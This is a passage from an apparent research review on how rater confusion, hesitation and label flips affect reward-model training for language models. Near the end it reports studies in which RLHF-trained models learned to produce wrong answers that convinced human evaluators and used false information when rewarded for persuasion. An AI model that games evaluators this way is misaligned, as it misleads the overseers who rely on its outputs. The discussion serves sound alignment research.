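Brain activity can also predict a person's rating. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten people, who each judged whether 130 AI-generated images were satisfactory. The best classifier predicted "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" correctly 81% of the time. Participants rated each image twice in immediate succession, and the researchers excluded every image on which the two ratings differed, because they thought inconsistent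 answers reflected ambiguity and would not produce a clear signal. This was sensible for building a satisfaction detector, but it removed the cases a confusion flag is meant to find, where people would not repeat their labels.

### Why people hesitate over good answers

Looping, switching and slow responses might be signs of confusion, but people also hesitate when they understand both options and like them about equally. An experienced programmer comparing two correct explanations of quicksort might go back and forth several times because one is shorter and the other is friendlier. Her mouse movements could look the same as those of a novice who can't follow either explanation.

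Psychologists describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option builds up over time until the person commits. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies it to preference labels. A rater's leaning starts at zero and changes according to

S(t) = (r_A − r_B)t + B(t),

where r_A and r_B are the scores she would give the two responses, t is time and B(t) is random fluctuation. She chooses A when S reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. If she likes A much better, her leaning moves quickly and steadily towards ½. If she likes them equally, it wanders until chance carries it to one side.

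Under this model, the probability of choosing A is sigmoid(r_A − r_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The average time to choose is tanh(g/2) / (2g) in the model's own units, where g is the gap between the scores and tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1.

| Gap between the scores | Chance of choosing the preferred response | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
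| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |

A slow answer is only weak evidence of a close call. A tie takes just 8% longer on average than a gap of 1, but decision times for ties have a standard deviation of about 80% of their mean, so an analyst would need many decisions to tell a tie from a modest preference. Real response times also include reading time, which depends on the length of the text and the speed of the reader.

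In the model, a rater who likes two responses equally will choose differently on a second occasion half the time, so her label is unreliable even though she understood everything. Explaining the responses to her would not help, and neither would deleting her label, because a reward model learns from evenly split votes to give two responses similar scores. If a developer deleted every slow label as a sign of confusion, clear preferences would look more common in the remaining data than they are.

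A developer who has several raters' labels for the same pair could partly distinguish hesitation caused by confusion from hesitation caused by evenly matched responses. If most raters choose quickly and agree, but one takes much longer than usual, the responses are probably not evenly matched and that rater may be confused. If everyone hesitates and the votes split, the responses are more likely to be evenly matched, although a pair that nobody understands would produce the same pattern.

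### Response time, stated strength and agreement

Researchers have mostly used response time to estimate how strongly someone prefers a response. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response time to reward model training, again using a drift-diffusion model, and reports that experiments with image preferences support the approach. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response time with two other signals of preference strength on text.

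The method uses only how the signals rank by size. Suppose a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another. The method trains the reward model to score each chosen response above the rejected one, and to put a wider gap between the two scores in the faster comparison. It compares times only from the same rater, because some people are slower than others.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with three different signals from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters compared pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. The signals were agreement among the four raters, response time, and stated strength, which is whether a rater called the preference slight or clear. The researchers measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Using agreement raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and the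 model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one. Stated strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Response time performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that it was not a useful signal in this dataset.

Response time may have failed only in MultiPref. Raters there also had to state the strength of each preference, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and give reasons, and the recorded time probably included some of the time spent on this extra work. In the image study, where people only pressed a key, response time did predict confidence. A company that wanted to use timing would therefore do better to record when the rater chooses a response, separately from the time spent on the rest of the form.

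Agreement had an advantage over the other signals because it drew on four people's judgements, whereas a response time or a stated strength comes from one, but it costs about four times as much to collect. The dataset that supplied PreferRead's responses originally had only one label per pair, so agreement could not have been measured there. Agreement is also measured for each pair of responses, so it does not show which rater was confused. If all four raters read a clear explanation of a faulty program and missed the bug, their agreement would make the wrong label look especially reliable.

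The benchmark result is still some of the best evidence here that a signal collected alongside preference labels can improve a reward model. The other studies mostly showed that one rater behavior was related to another.

### Choosing again three days later

The most direct way to find labels a rater would not repeat is to have her judge the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten people returned and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

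| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Participants could also say that the responses were about the same, so some of the other 24 answers may not have been reversals. If nobody did, one would expect 68% consistency from people who pick their favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

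Confusion is unlikely to have caused most of the inconsistency. These people were reading answers to their own questions, so they should have understood the answers better than a hired rater would. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially. Many of the changes probably occurred because the two answers seemed about equally good, or because people weighed personal touches differently on different days.

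Stated strength can be used to detect labels that people will not repeat. Flagging every "slightly better" would have picked out 29 of the 75 labels. These included 12 of the 24 that changed, a sensitivity of 50%, and 17 of the 51 that stayed the same, a false-positive rate of 33%. The corresponding AUC of 0.58 is modest, but it comes from a single click on the rating form. None of the studies of gaze, mouse movements or brain activity reports how well its signals predict changed answers.

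With so few people, the difference between 59% and 74% could easily be chance (p is about 0.17, treating the 75 comparisons as independent). The researchers still kept only the "much better" labels for their main experiments, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgements. About a quarter of the "much better" answers had failed to repeat, so this filter would leave many unreliable labels in the data.

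Stated preference strength and confidence are easy enough to collect with every label, but Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that developers often discard confidence reports before training. Both signals also depend on raters noticing how unsure they are, and raters do not always monitor their choices closely. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their preferences.

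### Whether anyone has tested a confusion flag

No published study appears to have measured preference raters' confusion and checked whether it predicted unreliable labels, or to have used raters' faces or voices to decide which preference labels to keep. The detectors trained on learners' faces and speech have not been publicly applied to preference rating. Companies may have run such tests privately.

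Some researchers have used facial expressions as feedback for AI systems, not to flag unreliable labels. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' facial reactions to a sketching program's drawings to improve the program. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predicted from facial expressions whether people training a software agent would press a key for positive or negative feedback, with 79% accuracy in its best condition. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) learned to infer from observers' faces how well a task was going.

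All three use facial expressions as a rating of what the system did. A confusion flag would instead use them as evidence of whether a person's rating is reliable. The two uses can conflict, because a person may frown at a response she understands perfectly but thinks is bad. A system that treated every frown as confusion would discard some well-founded rejections.

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug et al., 2026) is the nearest attempt to measure mental difficulty during a conversation with an AI system. In this four-person pilot, two participants took part in a spoken spelling contest run by a chatbot, with words that generally became harder over ten rounds. A classifier trained on each person's brain activity during mental arithmetic estimated their workload during the contest. Estimated workload rose significantly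 over the rounds in one person. In the other, it peaked around the seventh round and then fell, with no significant overall trend. Tiredness could also have contributed to these changes, because the harder words came later. None of the participants compared responses or gave preference labels, and a person can work hard on a word without being confused by it.

Researchers have studied comprehension slightly more, but have not tested it directly. In Chang and colleagues' study, workers rated their knowledge of the topic before and after each conversation from 1 to 5, after the conversation had ended. The researchers have not analysed these ratings. They could be used to check whether workers who learned little were harder to predict, but not whether those workers chose worse responses. Each worker asked their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pair of responses, and new raters would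 have to do so to provide a comparison.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that existing preference datasets usually lack records of how long a rater had been working, what she had read beforehand, whether she had taken breaks and how heavy her workload was. Researchers therefore cannot work out which of most old labels came from confused raters. They would have to collect the signals while people are rating.

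## What a confusion flag would do to reward-model training

Suppose a company had recorded such signals, and every preference label came with an estimate of how likely the rater was to be confused. The company could drop the flagged labels, give them less weight in training, or soften them so that a vote for A counts as only a probable preference for A. It could also send the pair to another rater, or back to the same rater with a clearer explanation.

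### From a flag to an error rate

How far to trust a flagged label depends on how often such labels are wrong. Here a label is *wrong* if the rater would have picked the other response on understanding both. Let s be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater who understands the responses prefers A. Let e, the *flip rate*, be the chance that the recorded label is the opposite of that preference. Then

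P(label A) = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s).

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for slips, but it covers wrong labels of any kind. If s is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the probability of a vote for A is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If e is 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever s is, so the label carries no information about the responses. If e is above 0.5, a vote for A is evidence for B.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each label its own flip rate. They estimate it from the length of the responses, how predictable a language model finds the wording, and the gap between the scores, because long or unpredictable text is probably harder to judge. A confusion detector could supply the estimate instead. Suppose that confused raters are wrong on 45% of their labels and other raters on 25%, and let c be the probability that a rater was confused. Then

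e = 0.45c + 0.25(1 − c).

In this invented example, the flip rate is 0.25 for a rater who was certainly not confused and 0.45 for one who certainly was. A developer would have to measure both rates, perhaps by having experts recheck a sample of labels. The developer would also have to check c, the probability that a rater was confused, because a detector can rank raters well and still give poor probabilities. If only a fifth of the raters who score 0.8 are confused, c should be 0.2 for them.

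The next table shows how strongly one label with a flip rate of 0.29 pushes the reward model's two scores apart. The weighted version multiplies the ordinary push by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, so the multiplier is 1 for a label that is never wrong and 0 for a coin toss. The softened version counts the label as 71% of a vote for the chosen response and 29% of a vote for the other. The last column shows the push when training uses the flipped-label formula.

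| Current gap in favour of the chosen response | Ordinary label | Weighted | Softened | Flipped-label formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

With the flipped-label formula, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model has almost no effect, because a flip is the most likely explanation. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes a mistaken reward model harder to correct. Softening has a different drawback. When the reward model already agrees with the rater, a softened label pulls the scores back together, which accounts for the negative numbers.

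Suppose A is obviously better and 29% of the votes on such pairs are flipped. Ordinary training would give A a 71% probability. Softening every vote would lower this to 59% (0.71² + 0.29²), in effect counting the errors twice. The flipped-label formula could in principle recover a probability near 100%.

Experiments on softening have had mixed results. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained chatbots directly on preference labels, using the Bradley-Terry formula but no separate reward model. They flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random and compared the resulting chatbots with one trained on the original labels. With no correction, the chatbots trained on flipped labels won 40.7% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm. With softening, they won only 36.8%. But in most of Xu and colleagues' tests, softening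 did better than no correction.

Xu and colleagues' method did much better than softening in their tests. With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset, a small model trained with their method ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, compared with 52% without correction. However, they simulated the flips from features of the text, and their method used one of those features, length, to find the flipped labels. Real errors may have causes the developer has not thought to measure.

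Evidence on the simpler options is also indirect. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports that weighting training examples works for reward models on real human preferences, though the weights do not come from confusion. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled the pairs. A larger model trained on the 30% of labels the small one was most confident about scored 70.0 for accuracy, against 66.7 with all the labels. Dropping labels that human raters were unsure about has had weaker effects. When Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this using raters' stated confidence in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, their chatbot's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on one benchmark but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on another.

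### How much an imperfect flag would help

Suppose 10% of 10,000 labels come from confused raters, and the error rates are still 45% for confused raters and 25% for the others. The 25% figure is roughly consistent with observed agreement. Two people who each err independently on 25% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of them, and *Aligning to Illusions* quotes 63% agreement between researchers and raters for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Some of that disagreement must be due to taste, so the true error rate is probably lower.

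A detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 25% would flag 600 labels from confused raters and 2,250 from other raters, so only 21% of the flagged labels would come from confused raters. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, its AUC would be about 0.74, better than the face detectors tested in natural settings. Before filtering, 2,700 of the 10,000 labels are wrong (27.0%). Dropping the flagged labels would remove about 832 wrong ones and leave about 1,868 among the remaining 7,150 (26.1%). Even a perfect detector would lower the error rate only to 25.0%, because most errors come from raters who are not confused.

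Dropping labels also leaves less data for training. For an evenly matched pair, a label that is wrong with probability e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as one that is never wrong, so 10,000 labels with an error rate of 27% carry about as much information as 2,116 perfect ones. The table compares this example with one in which half the labels come from confused raters.

| | 10% from confused raters | 50% from confused raters |
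|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all labels | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Error rate after dropping flagged labels | 26.1% | 32.0% |
| Error rate with a perfect detector | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Value in perfect labels, ignoring the flag | 2,116 | 900 |
| Value after dropping flagged labels | 1,631 | 749 |
| Value if flagged and unflagged labels get separate flip rates | 2,124 | 950 |

In both cases, dropping the flagged labels lowers the error rate but leaves less information overall. Keeping every label and using the flag to set e is better, though with 10% confusion the gain is under half a percent. This calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. If confused raters err in the same direction, dropping their labels might be worth the lost information.

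These figures also hold only if flagged and missed confused raters are wrong equally often, and the same is true of raters who aren't confused. But a camera might mostly catch people who frown while working something out, like the woman who found the bug in the program that removes negative numbers. If flagged confused raters were wrong 35% of the time and missed ones 60%, dropping the flagged labels would leave the error rate at 27.0%. If the detector mostly caught people who stayed stuck, so that flagged confused raters were wrong 50% of the time and missed ones 37.5%, the error rate would fall to 25.7%.

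Relabeling flagged pairs keeps data that discarding them would lose. If experts were wrong on only 10% of pairs, having them relabel the 2,850 flagged pairs would cut the overall error rate to 21.5%, compared with 22.2% if they relabeled 2,850 pairs chosen at random. Nearly all of the improvement would come from using experts, and only 0.7 percentage points from the flag.

A second ordinary rater might find the explanation just as hard to follow, so the company would need someone who knows the subject. Giving the original rater a clearer explanation addresses the cause of the confusion, but if it hints at which response is better, the new label will partly reflect the explainer's preference.

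A company could also let raters decline to choose. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge" as well as A or B. A separate button for "I don't understand these responses" would be more useful for detecting confusion, since "both bad / cannot judge" mixes pairs the rater could not follow with pairs the rater understood and thought were bad.

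### How reward models respond to wrong labels

Whether removing one wrong label in a hundred is worthwhile depends on how much wrong labels harm a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) as reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels. Wu measured each model's average *reward margin*, the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

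Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. These flips were in addition to any errors already in the dataset. If confused raters guess at random, half of their labels are wrong, so they would have to guess on about a third of the labels to halve DeBERTa's margin and about two thirds to halve Gemma's.

Accuracy fell only slightly at the lower flip rates. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. The flipped-label formula explains much of the difference between accuracy and margin. If raters who are not confused choose the better response 95% of the time, a flip rate of 16.3% lowers the share of labels favoring that response to 80%. The fitted gap then falls from 3 to 1.4, but the better response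 still has the higher score. Random flips therefore shrink the gaps long before they reverse them, and a developer who checks only accuracy will not notice the shrinkage.

A smaller gap does no harm if the responses stay in the same order, but the order changed too. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained without flipped labels. This rose to 20% of pairs with 30% of labels flipped and 44% with half flipped. Some of these changes may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

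Wu also used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with the uncorrupted reward model. The improvement over a random response shrank as more labels were flipped, and vanished when half were flipped. Yet every corrupted model's scores for its own choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The test exaggerates the uncorrupted model's advantage, because that model was in effect scoring its own choices. Wu did not train a chatbot on the reward models' scores.

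Both of Wu's models are small by commercial standards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on data in which some labels were completely arbitrary. Arbitrary labels are closer to what guessing would produce. The model's average score on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary, and to 0.532, about chance, when all of them were. If 10% of labels came from confused raters who guessed independently, a reward model would probably suffer little.

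Which labels are wrong may matter more than how many are wrong. Wu also flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping close pairs nearly eliminated the reward signal and reversed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs, whereas flipping clear-cut pairs reversed 23%. This is surprising because a truly even pair has no correct label to flip. In Luo and colleagues' mathematical analysis, clear-cut pairs determine which qualities the model rewards, and close pairs mainly determine the size of the reward gaps. Someone should repeat Wu's experiment before a developer uses it to decide which labels to protect.

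Confusing pairs, moreover, need not be close: the two quicksort explanations are far apart for anyone who can follow them.

### When confused raters lean the same way

Reward models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50% the ordinary correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39, so length still affected the order of the scores. Nobody had added a preference for long responses to the labels, but the random flips seem to have weakened subtler signals and left the model more dependent on length.

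Confused raters who fall back on length or fluency could make this worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a formula, part of their untested hypothesis about distressed raters, that can also describe confused ones. They let the scores depend on the rater's state, z:

P(A preferred in state z) = sigmoid(r_A(z) − r_B(z)).

A reward model that ignores the states learns from the average of these probabilities. Suppose raters who understand the quicksort responses score the correct one 2 points above the wrong one and choose it 88% of the time. Suppose also that confused raters score the correct one 1 point below the wrong one, because the wrong one is easier to read, and choose the correct one 27% of the time. The table compares these confused raters with confused raters who choose at random.

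| Share of raters confused | Votes for the correct response if confused raters toss a coin | Votes for it if they prefer easier text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 82% |
| 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 70% | 61% | 45% |

If confused raters choose at random, the wrong response never becomes the more likely choice, however many raters are confused. If they share a preference for easier text, it does once more than about 62% of raters are confused. Adding raters to each pair then makes the majority vote less accurate. For example, if each rater has a 45% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of three is correct only 43% of the time.

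Few datasets would have a 62% confusion rate overall, but a single hard explanation could easily confuse that share of raters. A company that sent every flagged pair to two more raters from the same pool might therefore collect three votes for the same mistake.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between raters in the same group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for the effective number of independent raters:

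N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation in preference rating. The correlation affects how precisely a developer can estimate preferences, but not the size of a shift that the raters share.

Later training could amplify a small shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that raising the probability of choosing a response from 50% to 53% would add about 0.12 to its score advantage. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. If that penalty has strength λ, ideal training would multiply the chatbot's odds of giving the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds would be about 3.3 times as high.

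Such errors are also harder to correct than random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests such errors by flipping labels according to response length, which creates a bias towards shorter text. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the average angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.59 when flips depended on an irrelevant feature, against 0.15 with correct labels. Their correction, which uses only the labels, reduced the 0.59 to 0.57. Once shared errors have misled the model, the correct labels are the ones that contradict it. A confusion flag could help most here because it is not derived from the labels.

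### What filtering would remove

Some kinds of prompt probably confuse raters more than others. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are for programming questions, that raters are confused on 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest, and that the detector is the same as before. It would flag 39% of the programming labels and 26% of the others. Dropping the flagged labels would reduce programming's share of the data from 20% to 17%. A perfect detector would reduce it to 13%, so improving the detector would remove more of the hardest material. The reward model would have less guidance on questions where users may find it hardest to spot a wrong answer.

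The labels that remain would also come from a different mix of people. On hard prompts, the filter would keep labels from experts and from people who had misunderstood without noticing.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured a similar effect when they removed the most inconsistent raters. This reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of raters at random would also have reversed some narrow majorities. But the researchers found that the inconsistent ratings were skewed in particular directions, so the filter both reduced noise and changed what the data recorded as harmful.

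They recommend excluding or down-weighting answers only when the rater had no real preference. When the question or the rating form caused the problem, they recommend fixing the question or form, or screening the raters. Confusion about a hard explanation seems closer to the second case, so asking again seems better than dropping the label.

A beginner's confusion can also be useful information. If the user who asked about quicksort is a beginner, an explanation that beginners cannot follow is a worse answer for that user, even if it is correct. Dropping the label would remove that evidence.

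Rewarding the chatbot for responses that do not confuse people would be riskier. The wrong quicksort explanation would score well, because a rater who has never programmed finds it easy to read. A chatbot could also avoid confusing people by leaving out exceptions, sounding certain or never contradicting the reader's beliefs. In the experiments with disagreeing characters, learners who were confused by the contradictions learned the most, so a tutoring chatbot trained this way might teach less.

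Ordinary preference labels already carry a milder form of this risk because each label reduces several judgements, such as correctness, safety and clarity, to a single choice, as Oprea and Bâra point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Developers can look for unreliable labels without recording anything about a rater's state. Huang and colleagues do this using votes from several raters on each pair. Their method starts with a rough estimate of the true preferences and measures how often each rater agrees with it. It then re-estimates the preferences, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

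Suppose two raters who are each right 65% of the time vote for B, and one who is right 90% of the time votes for A. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote and the raters err independently, there is a 72% probability that A is better, even though the majority chose B.

The method stores each rater's accuracy in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater votes for A, B or a tie when each of these is the true answer. "Confusion" here means mistaking one category for another, not feeling confused, so a rater who confidently picks the wrong response every time would have a matrix showing very low accuracy.

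Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, another dataset with several ratings per pair. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% in both datasets to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and the researchers left these pairs out of training. With MultiPref, the full method raised one chatbot's win rate on a benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, a larger gain than dropping low-confidence labels produced. Another chatbot's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

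This approach needs several votes per pair, which many datasets lack, and enough votes from each rater. The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. The approach also assumes each rater is equally accurate on every topic, so the quicksort rater's good judgement about recipes would increase the weight given to her guess about sorting. A confusion flag could apply to only her sorting label. And if most raters share a mistake, the method will treat the rater who understood as unreliable.

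When each pair has only one label, a developer can look for labels that contradict the model's scores. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses this approach to learn a weight for each label. The weights of flipped and correct labels differed clearly when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but overlapped more at 40%.

Luo and colleagues calculated the limit of what a single label can reveal. If a flip is as likely as not and the true gap between the scores is d, even someone who knew the true scores would misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability

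1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The lower-reward response still has a 27% chance when the gap is 1, and a 5% chance when it is 3. Reward gaps therefore can't reveal most flipped labels on close pairs. A confusion signal from the rater does not have this limit, because a person can look confused whatever the gap.

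When Luo and colleagues trained a real chatbot, their method flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. If 10% of labels come from confused raters, the hypothetical confusion detector flags 31% of the wrong labels and 28% of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues' method needs no camera and would find about the same share of errors with less than half the false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they flipped labels at random and real confusion may not cause random errors.

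The detector's flag could also be combined with the label's disagreement with the reward model. Suppose the reward model's scores are right, and a label prefers the response that scores 1 point lower. With the error rates in the example, the label has a 49% chance of being a flip if the detector did not flag the rater and a 53% chance if it did. If the company knew for certain whether the rater was confused, the chance would be 48% for a rater who was not confused and 69% for one who was.

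## Raters who do not notice, hide or misreport their confusion

A detector can only find confusion that leaves some trace. A rater who has misunderstood without noticing feels no confusion. Another may know that she is lost but hide it, and a third may tick whatever gets her to the next task. All three can produce wrong labels, but a form that makes confusion easier to admit won't help the first, who thinks she understood.

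### Unnoticed: feeling sure and being wrong

People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton et al., 2023) describes the standard test. People rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand a device such as a zipper, write a step-by-step explanation of it, and then rate themselves again. The second rating is usually lower. The illusion does not seem to affect knowledge of plain facts, such as capital cities. One proposed reason for it is that people mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. The quicksort rater may likewise think she understands the method because she knows that it sorts lists.

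Studies of reading come closer to a rater's task. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one, and take a test. Researchers then compare the judgements with the scores using *gamma*:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Gamma measures how well a reader's judgements of her own understanding match her test scores. It equals (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of texts that the judgements and scores put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*, average gammas are around 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, a reader scores higher on the text she thinks she understood better only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

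This also limits what a camera could detect. The face detector for silent readers was trained to predict students' own ratings of their confusion. If those ratings correlate with comprehension as weakly as readers' judgements do, even a detector that reproduced them perfectly would miss many cases where readers failed to understand.

Readers often judge their understanding by how familiar the topic is or how easily the text reads, so they can think they have understood an explanation that is clear but wrong. Their reading then looks normal. *How sure am I?* notes that people who don't realise they have missed something are less inclined to reread. The man who missed the bug in the list program had no reason to go back, so his mouse and eye movements would resemble those of someone who had understood. A detector that looks for hesitation would rate his label as among the more reliable.

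### Choosing one response and defending the other

Raters may also fail to notice what they have chosen. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu had 50 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies, each compare 20 pairs of responses. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen response and asked why it was better. On four pairs per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. The response had no A or B label, and the other one was no longer visible.

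Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. In 42 cases (21%), the participant's written reason drew on the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate".

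Wu did not test comprehension, so a missed swap does not show that someone misunderstood the responses. In 69 cases, the reason drew on the response the person had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. Those people remembered something they had liked and may not have read the new page. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, so many of the pairs were probably close, and a swap is easy to miss when someone likes both responses about equally. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference labels, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary rating work.

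The experiment is better evidence about written reasons. Besides the 42 reasons that defended a rejected response, 71 were as vague as "Good response. I like it". A company that asks raters to justify their choices will therefore collect many reasons that do not show whether the rater understood.

### Wrong explanations that convince people

Training on human feedback may produce answers that people misjudge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer or ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output as correct.

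| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The output hardly became more accurate. On the stories, evaluators also declared complete confidence in wrong answers more often. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540). A detector based on time would have registered a 3% change on the programs, while the acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

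The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Evaluators relied on a few tests of their own instead of following the logic, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. An evaluator who sees every test pass has a fairly good reason to feel sure the program is correct, even without understanding it.

Other researchers have since challenged the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that, by another AI model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The code also never gave the reward model the stories. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for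 the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the other two settings or the study with human evaluators.

The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is useful evidence that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned mainly to sound right. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the same mechanism, finding that models rewarded only for shifting a simulated listener's belief in a defendant's guilt used more false information and misrepresentation. Preference rating can create a similar incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that an answer that only looks sourced can be told apart from one that is sourced only if somebody checks, and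 preference pipelines usually skip this check because it is expensive.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates hard science and maths problems with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none. The last column is the difference between the first two, and a larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

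| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that it was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, since the full reasoning produced the same difference. Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54% to 58% in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance. The one-sided argument did look worse among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, who judged 51% of answers correctly with it, compared with 57% with both sides.

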